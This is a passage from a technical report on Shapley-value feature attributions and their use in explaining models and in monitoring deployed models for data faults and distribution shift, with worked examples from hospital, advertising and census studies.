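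Dividing examples into groups before averaging their explanations can also help when explaining a model's inputs. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (2025) explains a detector of machine-written text. For every dataset, class and method of combining explanations in the study, collecting important phrases separately for each type of remark, such as a question or request, gave lists that were more relevant to individual predictions than one list for all dialogues.

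### Averages that hide a feature

Positive and negative attributions can cancel. If two hospitals perform the same number of operations, and a feature lowers the loss by 300 on each operation at one and raises it by 300 on each at the other, the feature's SAGE value is zero. Splitting the data by hospital reveals the problem, but an analyst has to think of splitting it that way.

Taking absolute values prevents cancellation between examples, but not within a single attribution. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that a model can depend on a feature whose attribution is exactly zero on every example in the data. To see how this can happen with marginal averaging, suppose the data contain only four equally common kinds of example.

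| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | In the data? | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | Yes | −1 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | Yes | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | No | −3 |
| (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) | No | 3 |

On real data, the output always equals $x_1$. For the input $(1, 0)$, revealing $x_1$ before $x_2$ changes the average prediction from 0 to −1, because half of the values filled in for $x_2$ create an input that never occurs. Revealing $x_1$ after $x_2$ changes the prediction from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets no credit and $x_2$ gets all of it. The same happens for $(-1, 0)$, and on the other two inputs both features get zero.

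Loss attributions can be even more misleading here. If the labels also equal $x_1$, the model is perfect. Yet when the loss is computed on the average prediction, the SAGE values are −0.5 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ appears harmful even though it alone determines the label.

This model is contrived, and it's unclear how often trained models come close to it. But training does little to control what a model does with inputs that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the attributions, so that the examples being explained include the unusual combinations. In the example above, this raises the mean absolute attribution of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature with an average near zero on shuffled data has little effect on the model, so an analyst can safely drop it. A high average doesn't show that a feature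 must be kept, since it may come only from the feature's effect on impossible inputs.

### From the model to the world

An accurate description of a model may still misrepresent the world. For example, Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. When they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a linear model began to give weight to irrelevant features to compensate for the curve it could not fit. This could happen even when the linear model was as accurate as a tree-based one. A summary plot of its attributions would correctly show that the model uses those features, but a reader who took them for risk factors would be wrong.

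A feature can also be useful for prediction without being a cause. *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from a patient's genes and chest pain. Chest pain may get a large attribution, but the cancer causes the pain, so painkillers would not lower the risk. Smoking gets no credit under marginal averaging because the model does not use it. It may get some under conditional averaging, but neither attribution measures how quitting would change a smoker's risk.

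The patterns in the mortality and hospital data have the same limits. The interaction between age and blood pressure might mean that high blood pressure does more harm to the young, or that the people it would have harmed most died before they could join the survey in old age. The start time of an operation helps the hospital model predict its length because of how the hospitals plan their day, and moving a short operation to 7:30 would not make it longer.

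## Monitoring a deployed model with loss attributions

A monitoring plot shows one feature's loss attributions in time order, so an analyst can see when that feature began to raise the loss. This can happen after a distribution shift, when the data a deployed model receives differs from the data it learned from. For example, staff may start recording a field differently, or surgeons may adopt a faster technique. Averaging or clustering explanations ignores when each example arrived, so neither shows when such a change began.

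### The procedure

Monitoring with loss attributions takes six steps:

1. Store the inputs of every prediction, and add the label once the outcome is known.
2. Compute the loss attributions of each labelled example, always with the same loss function and background data.
3. Put each feature's attributions in the order in which the model made the predictions.
4. Smooth them, for example by averaging over several hundred neighboring examples, because single attributions are noisy.
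5. Test whether the average in a recent period differs from the average in an earlier one.
6. Investigate the features that changed, by asking the people who record them and by rerunning the model with corrected values.

The last step matters because different problems can produce the same plot. A line may rise because a field is broken and should be repaired, or because the world has changed and the model should be retrained.

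SHAP has a function that draws a monitoring plot for one feature at a time. Its documentation still describes the function as preliminary and subject to change.

### The hospital study

The main evidence for this method is the hospital study by Lundberg and colleagues. They collected records of 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016. The 2,185 features covered information available before each operation, such as diagnosis codes, procedure type, location and words from free-text notes. The model predicted how long the patient would spend in the procedure room. They trained it on the first year of data and used the next three years to simulate deployment.

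The researchers first plotted the model's squared error, averaged over the nearest 1,000 procedures. Many organizations monitor models this way today. The error rose at the end of the training year, as expected, because a model fits its training data more closely than new data. After that, the plot showed only short spikes that were hard to tell from chance. The plots of loss attributions showed three faults, one that the researchers had planted and two that nobody had noticed before.

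| Feature | Origin of the fault | Pattern in the monitoring plot | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room 6 | Planted | Sudden change from lowering the loss to raising it | Swapped room labels |
| General anesthesia | Found | Temporary spike early in the simulated deployment | Blank field at one hospital |
| Atrial fibrillation | Found | Gradual rise until the feature raised the loss | Shorter procedures |

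The researchers planted a fault by swapping the labels of rooms 6 and 13 from two-thirds of the way through the data onward, to imitate a common kind of programming mistake. The swap was not visible in the overall error. Counting how often each room appears would not have revealed it either if the two rooms were equally busy.

The anesthesia fault came from the hospital's record system. Completing a certain note normally set the anesthesia type to "general anesthesia", but this link had stopped working for a while. Nobody had noticed the gap while cleaning the data.

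The third feature marks patients having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In this procedure, doctors scar the tissue around the veins that enter the heart from the lungs, to block stray electrical signals. During the simulated deployment, the hospital began freezing the tissue with a balloon, which is faster than burning it point by point. Burning also became faster, thanks to catheters that measure how firmly they touch the heart wall, and specialized technicians shortened the preparation. The model kept predicting the longer times that were typical before these changes.

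A feature can raise the loss even if it still carries useful information, as with the overused slope described earlier. This happens, for instance, once ablations add less than half the time that the model allows for them.

To test the trend, Lundberg and colleagues compared the attributions for ablations among the first 30,000 procedures of the test period with those among the last 60,000. A t-test gave a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. They chose this feature after seeing its plot, but the P-value is still only about 10⁻¹⁵ when multiplied by 2,185 to allow for all the features they could have chosen. The t-test also treats procedures as independent, although the same teams perform many of them. The heart laboratory's own records provide stronger confirmation, since they show that average ablation times fell sharply during 2014.

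The two faults that the researchers discovered are better evidence than the room swap they planted, because they already knew which plot should show the swap and when. The study shows that monitoring plots can help people find real faults. But the researchers do not report how many of the other plots changed without a fault, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

### Why the overall loss can hide a fault

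A fault that affects few cases barely changes the average loss. Suppose that in a window of 1,000 cases, a fault raises the loss of 10 cases by one standard deviation of the loss. The overall mean rises by only 0.01 standard deviations, which can't be distinguished from noise because the standard error is $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.032 standard deviations. Within the 10 affected cases, the mean rises by one standard deviation, which is more than three times the standard error of $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32 standard deviations.

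In general, if a fault raises the loss by $\delta$ standard deviations in a fraction $q$ of $N$ cases, the rise measured in standard errors is

$$q\,\delta\sqrt{N} \ \text{ overall} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta\sqrt{qN} \ \text{ within the affected cases}.$$

When a fault affects 1% of cases, its signal in the overall mean is a tenth as strong as in the affected cases alone. The overall mean would need a window of 100,000 cases to show the fault as clearly as 10 affected cases do, and the whole hospital dataset has only 147,000.

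This calculation doesn't involve Shapley values, however. Plotting the average loss of operations in room 6 would also have avoided the dilution, and software could do the same for every room, diagnosis and procedure. Lundberg and colleagues compared their plots with the overall loss, not with the loss in subgroups, so their study doesn't show what the attributions add.

One possible benefit is less noise. Suppose a model only adds up the effects of its features. Operations in room 6 run 10 minutes longer than average and those in room 13 run 10 minutes shorter, and the model has learned both effects. The combined effect of the other features on the forecast has a standard deviation of 80 minutes, and unpredictable variation in the actual times has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. After someone swaps the two room labels, the model adds 10 minutes to operations labelled room 6 when it should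 subtract 10. The table shows three quantities an analyst could track for these operations, assuming normal distributions and rooms that each handle a small share of operations. The last column gives the number of operations needed for the change to reach three standard errors.

| Quantity | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 900 | 1,300 | 1,273 | 91 |
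| Loss attribution of the room | −100 | +300 | 1,000 | 56 |
| Change in loss from restoring only the room | −100 | +300 | 600 | 20 |

All three quantities rise by 400, but the attribution is somewhat less noisy than the loss. The difference between the loss with and without the room, when all other features are known, is the simplest quantity and the most sensitive. The Shapley value also averages over cases where other features are missing, which adds noise here. When a mistake appears in two fields and either is enough to spoil the forecast, the Shapley value still has an advantage over removing one feature at a time.

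A more important benefit is that loss attributions distinguish between features. When ablations became faster, the loss must have risen in any group containing many ablation patients, including groups defined by features the model ignores. But loss attributions with marginal averaging are zero for ignored features. In an additive model, a fall of 40 minutes in the true time raises each feature's loss attribution by 80 times its prediction attribution. The increase is 8,000 for a feature that added 100 minutes to the forecast and 800 for a room that added 10 minutes.

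The ablation feature therefore stands out, but the room's attribution also rises, even though nothing about the room has changed. A monitoring plot shows which features pushed the forecast in what is now the wrong direction. Those features are a good place to start an investigation, but the plot doesn't prove that they caused the error.

### Tests with deliberately corrupted data

The kilograms-to-pounds test by Chen and colleagues shows that a fault can be easier to see for one label than another. They trained their mortality model on survey data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014, with weight in the wrong units for the last four years. The loss attributions for weight clearly exposed the fault among people who died but not among survivors.

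Log loss explains the difference. Suppose a fault lowers a correct 10% risk of death to 5%. For people who die, the log loss rises from 2.30 to 3.00. For survivors, it falls from 0.11 to 0.05, as if the model had improved. If one person in ten dies, the average rises by only about 0.02, compared with 0.69 among those who die. Separate monitoring plots for each label are therefore useful, though rare labels leave few examples to average.

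Covert and colleagues ran similar tests with SAGE values. They trained a model on 36,169 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaigns and made three faulty versions of the test data. One moved every month forward by one, and the other two gave the length of the phone call in seconds or hours instead of minutes. Each fault made the model less accurate. The SAGE value of the month fell far below its value on clean validation data, and the SAGE value of call length also revealed the change of units.

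Covert and colleagues show that changing a feature's units leaves its SAGE value the same if the model converts the new units back before using them. The fall in the SAGE value therefore reflects a mismatch between the data and the model, which is what monitoring should detect.

The bank tests are encouraging for diagnosis, since SAGE helped identify the feature responsible for each fault. They provide little evidence about detection, because each fault affected every record and was large enough to lower overall accuracy, so ordinary monitoring could have raised an alarm. The tests do not show whether SAGE would detect a fault in 1% of records, or how often it would raise a false alarm.

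In some cases an analyst may not need the model. *Model independent feature attributions* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) applies Shapley values to the statistical dependence between the features and the labels. In a simulation where that dependence changed over time, the method gave results comparable to those of SAGE and SHAP without a fitted model. But it can miss faults that matter only because the model was fitted to data without them. For example, one of the paper's measures stays the same when every value of a feature is multiplied by a constant, so it could not detect a switch from kilograms to pounds in all the records.

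### Following a data stream

Some models keep learning after deployment, updating themselves with each new example. Recomputing SAGE values from scratch after every update would be slow, and old examples may no longer be representative. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023), in *iSAGE*, developed a version that updates its estimates one example at a time. When a labelled example arrives, the algorithm makes one pass of the SAGE sampling method described earlier, filling in missing features from recent examples. It then mixes the fall in loss credited to each feature, $\Delta_t(i)$, into that feature's running estimate:

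$$\hat\phi_t(i) = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\phi_{t-1}(i) + \alpha\,\Delta_t(i).$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how quickly the algorithm discounts older examples. If $\alpha$ is 0.001, an example loses half its weight after about 700 more examples, and the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 2,000. A larger value makes the estimate respond to faults sooner but also makes it noisier.

The algorithm stores a fixed number of recent examples, and each new example replaces a randomly chosen stored one. Drawing replacement values from this store is a form of marginal averaging. For conditional averaging, the algorithm trains a small decision tree for each feature to predict it from the other features, and draws replacement values from the matching branch.

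Muschalik and colleagues first applied iSAGE to a stream of electricity price data in which one feature has no values for about the first 20,000 examples. The scores showed that the model began to rely on that feature once its values appeared, a change that a plot of the model's accuracy would not have shown. A running version of permutation importance detected the same change, so the result does not favor Shapley values. Of the two methods, only iSAGE produces scores that add up to the total reduction in loss.

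They also simulated pressure sensors in a water network and trained a neural network to reproduce its own input. After a sensor failed, its score made it easy to identify. The sensor readings serve as their own labels here, so the loss can be computed without waiting for an outcome.

A third experiment compared the accuracy of iSAGE with that of recomputing SAGE values over a sliding window of recent examples. The researchers joined several simulated streams, each with its own model and known SAGE values, so that both the data and the model changed abruptly at each join. The table gives the mean squared error over 20 repetitions, for a window of 1,000 examples.

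| How often the data changed | iSAGE | Sliding window, same computation | Sliding window, 20 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| Sometimes | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| Rarely | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The sliding window did worst just after a change, because it applied the new model to examples from the old stream. In some cases it still settled on the correct values sooner than iSAGE. A hospital whose model stays fixed would not be applying a new model to old data, so the table probably overstates the advantage of iSAGE for that kind of monitoring.

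The choice between marginal and conditional averaging also affects the scores. In a simulated stream of applicants, those with salaries above 75,000 received no commission. Marginal averaging gave commission a substantial score, but conditional averaging gave it almost none because salary supplied the same information. A fault in the commission field might therefore show up under only one of the methods.

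When the model keeps learning, a falling score is also harder to interpret, because the feature may have become less informative or the model may have responded to a fault by relying less on the feature. Muschalik and colleagues say that researchers still need to rigorously evaluate how people use such changing explanations.

### Late labels and moving comparisons

Loss attributions can be computed only once the outcome is known. An operation's length is known the same day, but the kidney model predicts what will happen within four years, so a fault could persist for years before it shows up in the loss attributions. A patient whose kidneys fail after six months also gets a label then, while a patient whose kidneys keep working gets one only after the full four years. Among recent patients, all the known labels would therefore be failures, and comparing them with older patients would show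 a change even if nothing had gone wrong. The analyst has to wait until both outcomes have had time to appear, or rely on methods that estimate performance before labels arrive. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method.

The background data can hide a fault even when every label is available. Suppose a software update adds 10 years to every recorded age, and an additive model adds two minutes to its forecast for each year of age. Every forecast becomes 20 minutes longer, which raises the average squared error by 400 if the forecasts were right on average before. With independent features and background data from before the update, the whole 400 appears in the attributions of age. If the background data come from after the update, they contain the same mistake, so the forecast is already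 20 minutes too long before age is known. The 400 then goes into the base value, and the attributions of age do not change.

It is therefore safer to keep background data from a period when the model worked well, and to plot the base value along with the features. iSAGE continually refreshes its background data, so it might show such a fault only until faulty records fill its store.

Correlated features can also make a problem harder to spot. A hospital record may describe an ablation in a diagnosis code, a procedure code and several words of a note. If a tree model uses all of them, the increase in loss is spread over several plots, each with a small share. Because the attributions are additive, an analyst can sum those of related fields and plot the total. This makes the size of the problem clearer, but someone still has to find out which field, if any, is wrong.

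### Thousands of features, thousands of tests

Testing every feature separately produces many false alarms. If nothing has changed, 2,185 tests at the 5% level will give about 109 false alarms on average. Repeating the tests every month for three years would give more than 3,900, and a team that investigated them all would soon stop trusting the system.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 2,185 features, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.00002, so a change has to reach about 4.2 standard errors instead of 2. The 10 affected cases in the earlier calculation, at 3.2 standard errors, would no longer raise an alarm, but about 18 would. Monitoring plots lose some of their advantage over the overall loss, because the overall loss needs only one test. They remain much more sensitive to rare faults.

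*Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) builds this correction into TRIPODD, a method that compares an older and a newer set of labelled examples. The method measures how much adding a given feature to each subset of the other features lowers the average loss, with missing features set to zero. The feature's score is the largest difference in this reduction between the older and newer examples, across all subsets. When there are many features, it samples subsets.

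The method sets a threshold for suspicious scores by pooling the data from the two periods, repeatedly drawing pairs of samples from the pool, and recomputing the score for each pair. This gives the distribution of scores expected by chance. With 2,185 features and a 5% error rate, the threshold would be exceeded by chance only once in 43,700 draws, so estimating it directly would take at least that many draws.

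TRIPODD can detect changes that a Shapley value averages away. If a feature starts to raise the loss when added first and to lower it by the same amount when added last, its loss attribution may not change, but the largest difference will. But the scores do not add up to the change in loss, so they don't show how much each feature contributed to it. In experiments on 10 synthetic and 5 real datasets, Panda and colleagues found that TRIPODD did better than earlier methods that identify the features involved, and about as well as methods that only detect a change.

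Neither correction accounts for dependence between examples, such as operations by one surgical team that works slowly for a week. Comparing weekly or team averages would be more cautious but would detect faults later.

### Use in live systems

Recent monitoring studies mostly track prediction attributions instead of loss attributions. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, which covers emergency hospital admissions during the COVID-19 pandemic, averages prediction attributions over fixed periods to track each feature's importance. The retrospective analysis *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* plots the mean absolute size of the attributions monthly. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses changes in SHAP attributions to look for the causes of failing supply-chain forecasts.

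Prediction attributions can miss a shift. In one experiment in *FMMO* (2026), the five most important features of a random forest and their average attributions stayed the same under a shift that another detector caught. Loss attributions might have changed if the shift had made the predictions worse, but the experiment did not include them.

No one appears to have published a prospective or production study of loss attributions. The hospital study replayed old records with every label already available, and the other tests used simulated faults or existing datasets. It remains unknown how many alarms a working hospital would receive in a month and how many would reveal a fault worth fixing.

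## Monitoring without labels and tracing a change in performance to a change in the data

Loss attributions require labels, which may arrive late or never. A bank, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Without labels, an analyst has only the inputs, the predictions and the prediction attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes this stage, before predictions reach the people they affect, from a later one when labels may make it possible to measure performance directly.

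### Explanation shift

If the data change in a way that matters to the model, the prediction attributions of new examples should look different from those of old ones. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, test for this with a classifier:

1. Compute prediction attributions for old examples that the model did not train on.
2. Compute them for the new examples.
3. Mark the old examples 0 and the new ones 1, and train a classifier, usually a logistic regression, to predict the mark from the attributions.
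4. Measure how well it does on examples kept aside. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random new example a higher score than a random old one. An AUC of 0.5 means that it cannot tell them apart.
5. Read the classifier's coefficients to see which features give the new examples away.

The method does not flag a change in a feature that the model ignores, because that feature's attributions stay at zero. It can also detect changes that cancel out in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two features, one spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2, and the two ranges then swap. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but with the old background data the average attribution rises by 1 for one feature and falls by 1 for the other. This is a real change in how the model reaches its predictions, but the model is as accurate as before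 if the labels still equal the sum.

### Two features that become correlated

Mougan and colleagues also give an example with a linear model whose two features are independent in the old data and correlated in the new data, while each feature's own distribution stays the same. They conclude that the distribution of each feature's attributions still changes, so a test on attributions would detect a shift that a test on single features misses.

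Whether this is true depends on how one fills in missing features. Take the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their new correlation be $\rho$. The derivation uses conditional averaging, with the conditional distributions taken from the new data, which gives

$$\phi_1 = x_1 + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the variance of this attribution is about 1.31, up from 1. With marginal averaging, $\phi_1$ is $x_1$ in both periods, so its distribution does not change, and neither does that of $\phi_2$. Only their joint distribution changes, because high values of one now tend to occur with high values of the other.

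A logistic regression cannot detect this change. It scores each example by a weighted sum of the attributions, and every such sum has the same average in both periods, so the AUC stays at 0.5. A tree-based classifier could detect it. The planted fault in the hospital study would be hard to detect for a similar reason. If two equally busy operating rooms swap labels and the model is additive, the attributions for the room feature keep the same distribution, and only their pairing with the other features changes.

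The simulation avoids the problem by using a model that learned to multiply the features. With marginal averaging, each feature's attribution is then about $x_1x_2/2$, and its average rises from 0 to $\rho/2$. The researchers drew 50,000 examples for each period and set the new correlation $\rho$ to 0.2. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, detected no change in either feature (P-values of 0.33 and 0.60) but did detect a change in the attributions of both (P-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷). However, the average prediction also rises from 0 to 0.2, so monitoring the predictions alone would also have revealed the change.

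Mougan and colleagues compared marginal and conditional averaging on four prediction tasks with census data, and the AUCs agreed to about one part in a million. This agreement is unsurprising because they used linear models and a linear classifier. When the model is linear, both kinds of attribution are linear functions of the feature values, so the classifier can reach almost the same separation with either. The comparison gives little evidence of how the two would differ for trees or neural networks.

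### How it compares with simpler checks

Two experiments compared explanation shift with other ways of detecting a change. One used simulated data with a target of $x_1x_2 + x_3$ and raised the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1. The other used US census data on income. The researchers trained models on white people only, then mixed in a growing share of people from a group absent from the training data. Group membership was not a feature. The table shows the correlation between each method's output and the size of the change.

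| What the method compares | Simulated data | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Features one at a time, by Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All features together, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
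| Ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. It did nearly as well as explanation shift everywhere when applied to the predictions, and it needs no attributions. A correlation of this kind is also higher when a method's output rises in a straight line, and it does not measure how early the method raises an alarm or how often it raises a false one.

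Explanation shift is more useful for identifying which features are involved. In another experiment, the researchers trained an income model on Californian data from 2014 and applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. To find the features responsible, they trained the classifier on 1,000 resamples of the data and compared its coefficients with those it gets when nothing has changed. California in 2018 was most like the old data and Puerto Rico was least like it, mainly because of place of birth. For an employment model, citizenship set Puerto Rico apart, and for a model of commuting times, Kansas differed most. The same change in population can therefore affect one model and barely affect another, which a comparison of the inputs alone would not show.

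### Changes that leave no trace

Prediction attributions are computed without the labels, so they cannot reveal a change that affects only the labels. When ablations became faster at the two hospitals, the patients need not have changed, so a classifier trained on prediction attributions could have had an AUC of 0.5 while the errors grew.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of this work, presented the method as a potentially better indicator of falling performance than existing ones. The 2025 paper is more cautious. It states that the method cannot detect a change in only the relationship between features and labels, or predict how much performance will fall. It also cites proofs that no method can reliably predict the size of the fall without assumptions about the kind of change.

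If some new labels arrive, an analyst can train a second model on them and compare its attributions with those of the old model. In a simulation, this comparison revealed a changed relationship that did not show in the distributions of the features, the labels or the predictions. But the analyst could also use the new labels to compute loss attributions for the model in use.

### Corrupted features in an advertising system

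*Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI* (Vishnampet, Shenoy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from a live system, at Meta. The models estimate how likely people are to engage with an advertisement, and they keep learning from the results. A corrupted feature can therefore do lasting damage. If it inflates an advertisement's predicted engagement, more people see the advertisement and ignore it, and the model then trains on those responses.

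The company can soon detect a problem by comparing the expected number of responses with the actual number, but it is hard to find which of roughly a thousand features is responsible. For each example, the researchers replace one feature at a time with its default value and record the change in log loss. Because many examples have no label yet, they substitute the model's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. In this report's terms, the method is occlusion applied to a loss with a substitute label, not a Shapley value.

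A feature's score is the median size of its nonzero effects multiplied by the share of examples in which it has any effect. An expert examines the 30 features whose scores changed most from the same hour a day earlier. Comparing the same hour reduces the influence of daily patterns. With 10,000 examples from each period, the calculation takes about 20 million model runs.

Vishnampet and colleagues tested the method on eleven cases, ten simulated and one based on a real fault. The alternative was to rank features by the change in their correlation with the prediction, which takes much less computation.

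| Result | Replacing features | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted features in the top 30 | 15 of 22 (68%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Cases with at least one in the top 30 | 11 of 11 | 5 of 10 |

The correlation method's totals are smaller because it did not apply to the last case. In one case, it found all three corrupted features, while the other method found one. In the case based on a real fault, an encoding error had made two features about 30,000 times too large, and they ranked first and second. The team then added a normalization step to make the model less sensitive to such errors.

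In three of the simulated cases, the average prediction moved by less than 0.25%, but the corrupted feature ranked in the top 30. In practice, a change that small would probably not have set off the alarm that starts an investigation.

The team also tried computing the scores continuously and using them as an alarm. Many of the alerts were not due to corrupted features, because the scores also change when people's behavior changes. Vishnampet and colleagues give no figure for the false alarms, but they kept the continuous scores only to speed up investigations. Monitoring plots of loss attributions may lead to similar false alarms, because changes in behavior would affect them too.

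### Comparing rankings in SageMaker

Amazon sold a simpler check as part of SageMaker, its machine-learning service. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the tool ranks the features by their overall attribution in the training data and again in the live data. It then compares the rankings with a score called NDCG:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_{i} a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i} a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)} .$$

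Here $f_i$ and $f'_i$ are the features in place $i$ of the training and live rankings, and $a$ is a feature's attribution in the training data. Identical rankings score 1, and the tool raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

The documentation gives the example of a college admissions model. Test scores, grades and class rank have attributions of 0.70, 0.50 and 0.05 in training, but 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 in live data. The ranking has reversed, so the score is

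$$\frac{0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2}{0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2} \approx 0.69 .$$

The live attributions affect the score only through their order. If all three fell to a tenth of their training values, the score would still be 1. If only test scores and grades swapped ranks, it would be 0.93, and the tool would raise no alert even though the most important feature had changed. Mougan and colleagues found similar problems on census data, where the score often stopped changing once the new group made up more than 20% to 40% of the examples.

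On July 30, 2026, AWS stopped accepting new customers for the monitoring service that includes this check. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS plans no new features.

### Dividing a change in performance among changes in the data

The methods so far assign numbers to features. Another family of methods also uses the Shapley value, but the players are changes in the data, such as a change in the mix of patients. The game starts with the old data and applies the changes one at a time until it reaches the new data.

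*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to explain a change in a model's average performance. The method needs labelled data from both periods and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each player is one mechanism in the graph, which is the distribution of a variable given its direct causes. The value of a set of mechanisms is the model's performance when those mechanisms come from the new period and all the others come from the old one. No dataset with this mixture exists, so the method approximates it by giving more weight to the examples that would be more common in it. The data from the two periods must overlap, because weighting cannot add a kind of example that never appears in the data.

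For example, suppose ablations grow from 10% to 20% of operations and become faster. The model's average squared error rises from 1,000 to 2,600 on ablations and stays at 500 on other operations.

| What has changed | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 550 |
| Share of ablations | 600 |
| Length of ablations | 710 |
| Both | 920 |

The share of ablations accounts for 130 (the average of 50 and 210) of the increase of 370, and their length accounts for the other 240. A hospital could use this split to decide whether retraining is worthwhile, because a new model could adapt to the faster technique but might still predict ablations less accurately than other operations.

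The same change in the data can count as one change or several, depending on the causal graph. If an illness causes a symptom and becomes more common, only one mechanism has changed. Someone who drew the arrow from symptom to illness would find two changes, in how common the symptom is and in how often it indicates the illness, and would split the attribution between them. Zhang and colleagues validated the method on synthetic and real datasets, but an analyst with a wrong graph could not tell from the result that it was wrong, because the shares always add up to the total change in performance.

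Related methods define the players differently. *Explaining Drift using Shapley Values* (2024) uses one player for each feature's distribution and one for the relationship between the features and the output. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, explain changes in predictions instead of performance, and can treat groups of features or examples as players. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* first searches for a subgroup in which performance has fallen badly, then looks for the variables that explain the fall. Starting with a subgroup makes it easier to detect rare faults, which an average would dilute.

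### Explanatory Performance Estimation

Explanatory Performance Estimation, a method by Decker and colleagues, requires only the model, labelled old examples and unlabelled new ones. It links the new examples to similar old ones using optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions with the least total movement. It uses these links to estimate how much the model's performance has changed, then divides that estimate among the features using Shapley values.

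This can be viewed as the loss game from earlier sections with two changes. Each new example's background is its old counterpart instead of a random example, and its label comes from that counterpart. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that an example keeps its label when its features shift.

This assumption holds in the earlier hospital example, where recorded ages become 10 years too high. Optimal transport would match each record with one 10 years younger, and the operation would take as long as before. The method therefore correctly assigns the whole increase of 400 in the squared error to age, as loss attribution does.

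Now suppose the records are right and the hospital has begun treating patients who are 10 years older. If their operations take 20 minutes longer, as the model forecasts, the model's accuracy has not changed. But the data without labels are the same as when the records were wrong, so the method again reports an increase of 400.

Decker and colleagues report better results than several alternatives on image, audio and tabular data. The assumption is most plausible for faults in sensors or recording, such as a blurred image that still shows the same object, and least plausible when the population itself changes.

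### ShapShift

*SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou et al., 2026) explains a change in a model's average prediction, such as a rise in the share of loans that a bank's model approves. The method needs the model and two sets of inputs, but no labels or causal graph. Its players are the probabilities at the splits of a decision tree. At each split, these are the shares of the examples reaching it that go each way. For a single tree, these probabilities and the values in the leaves determine the average prediction.

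The paper illustrates the idea with two yes-or-no features. Its numbers fit the earlier heart surgery tree, which gives 140 minutes for heart surgery on younger patients, 200 for heart surgery on older patients, and 80 for other operations.

| Share of all operations | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, over 60 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart surgery, 60 or under | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Other surgery, over 60 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
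| Other surgery, 60 or under | 0.2 | 0.3 |

These four shares would make poor Shapley players because they must sum to 1. Raising the first from 0.1 to 0.3 on its own gives a total of 1.2, and there are many ways to adjust the others to bring the total back to 1. The probabilities at the splits work better because each can change separately. Here the share of heart surgery rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the share of heart patients over 60 rises from 0.25 to 0.6.

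| Probabilities taken from the new data | Average forecast in minutes |
|---|---|
| Neither | 110 |
| Share of heart surgery | 117.5 |
| Share of heart patients over 60 | 118.4 |
| Both | 128 |

Growth in heart surgery accounts for 8.55 minutes of the 18-minute increase, and the shift toward older heart patients accounts for the other 9.45. A check on age alone would have found no change, because half of all patients are over 60 in both periods.

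The attribution depends on how the tree is arranged, though. A tree that splits on age first and procedure second can give the same forecasts. Its players are the share of patients over 60, which has not changed, and the share of heart surgery within each age group. That share rises from 0.2 to 0.6 among the older patients and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 among the others. The method would then attribute +24 minutes to the older group and −6 to the younger one. Both accounts are accurate, but a manager might draw different conclusions from them.

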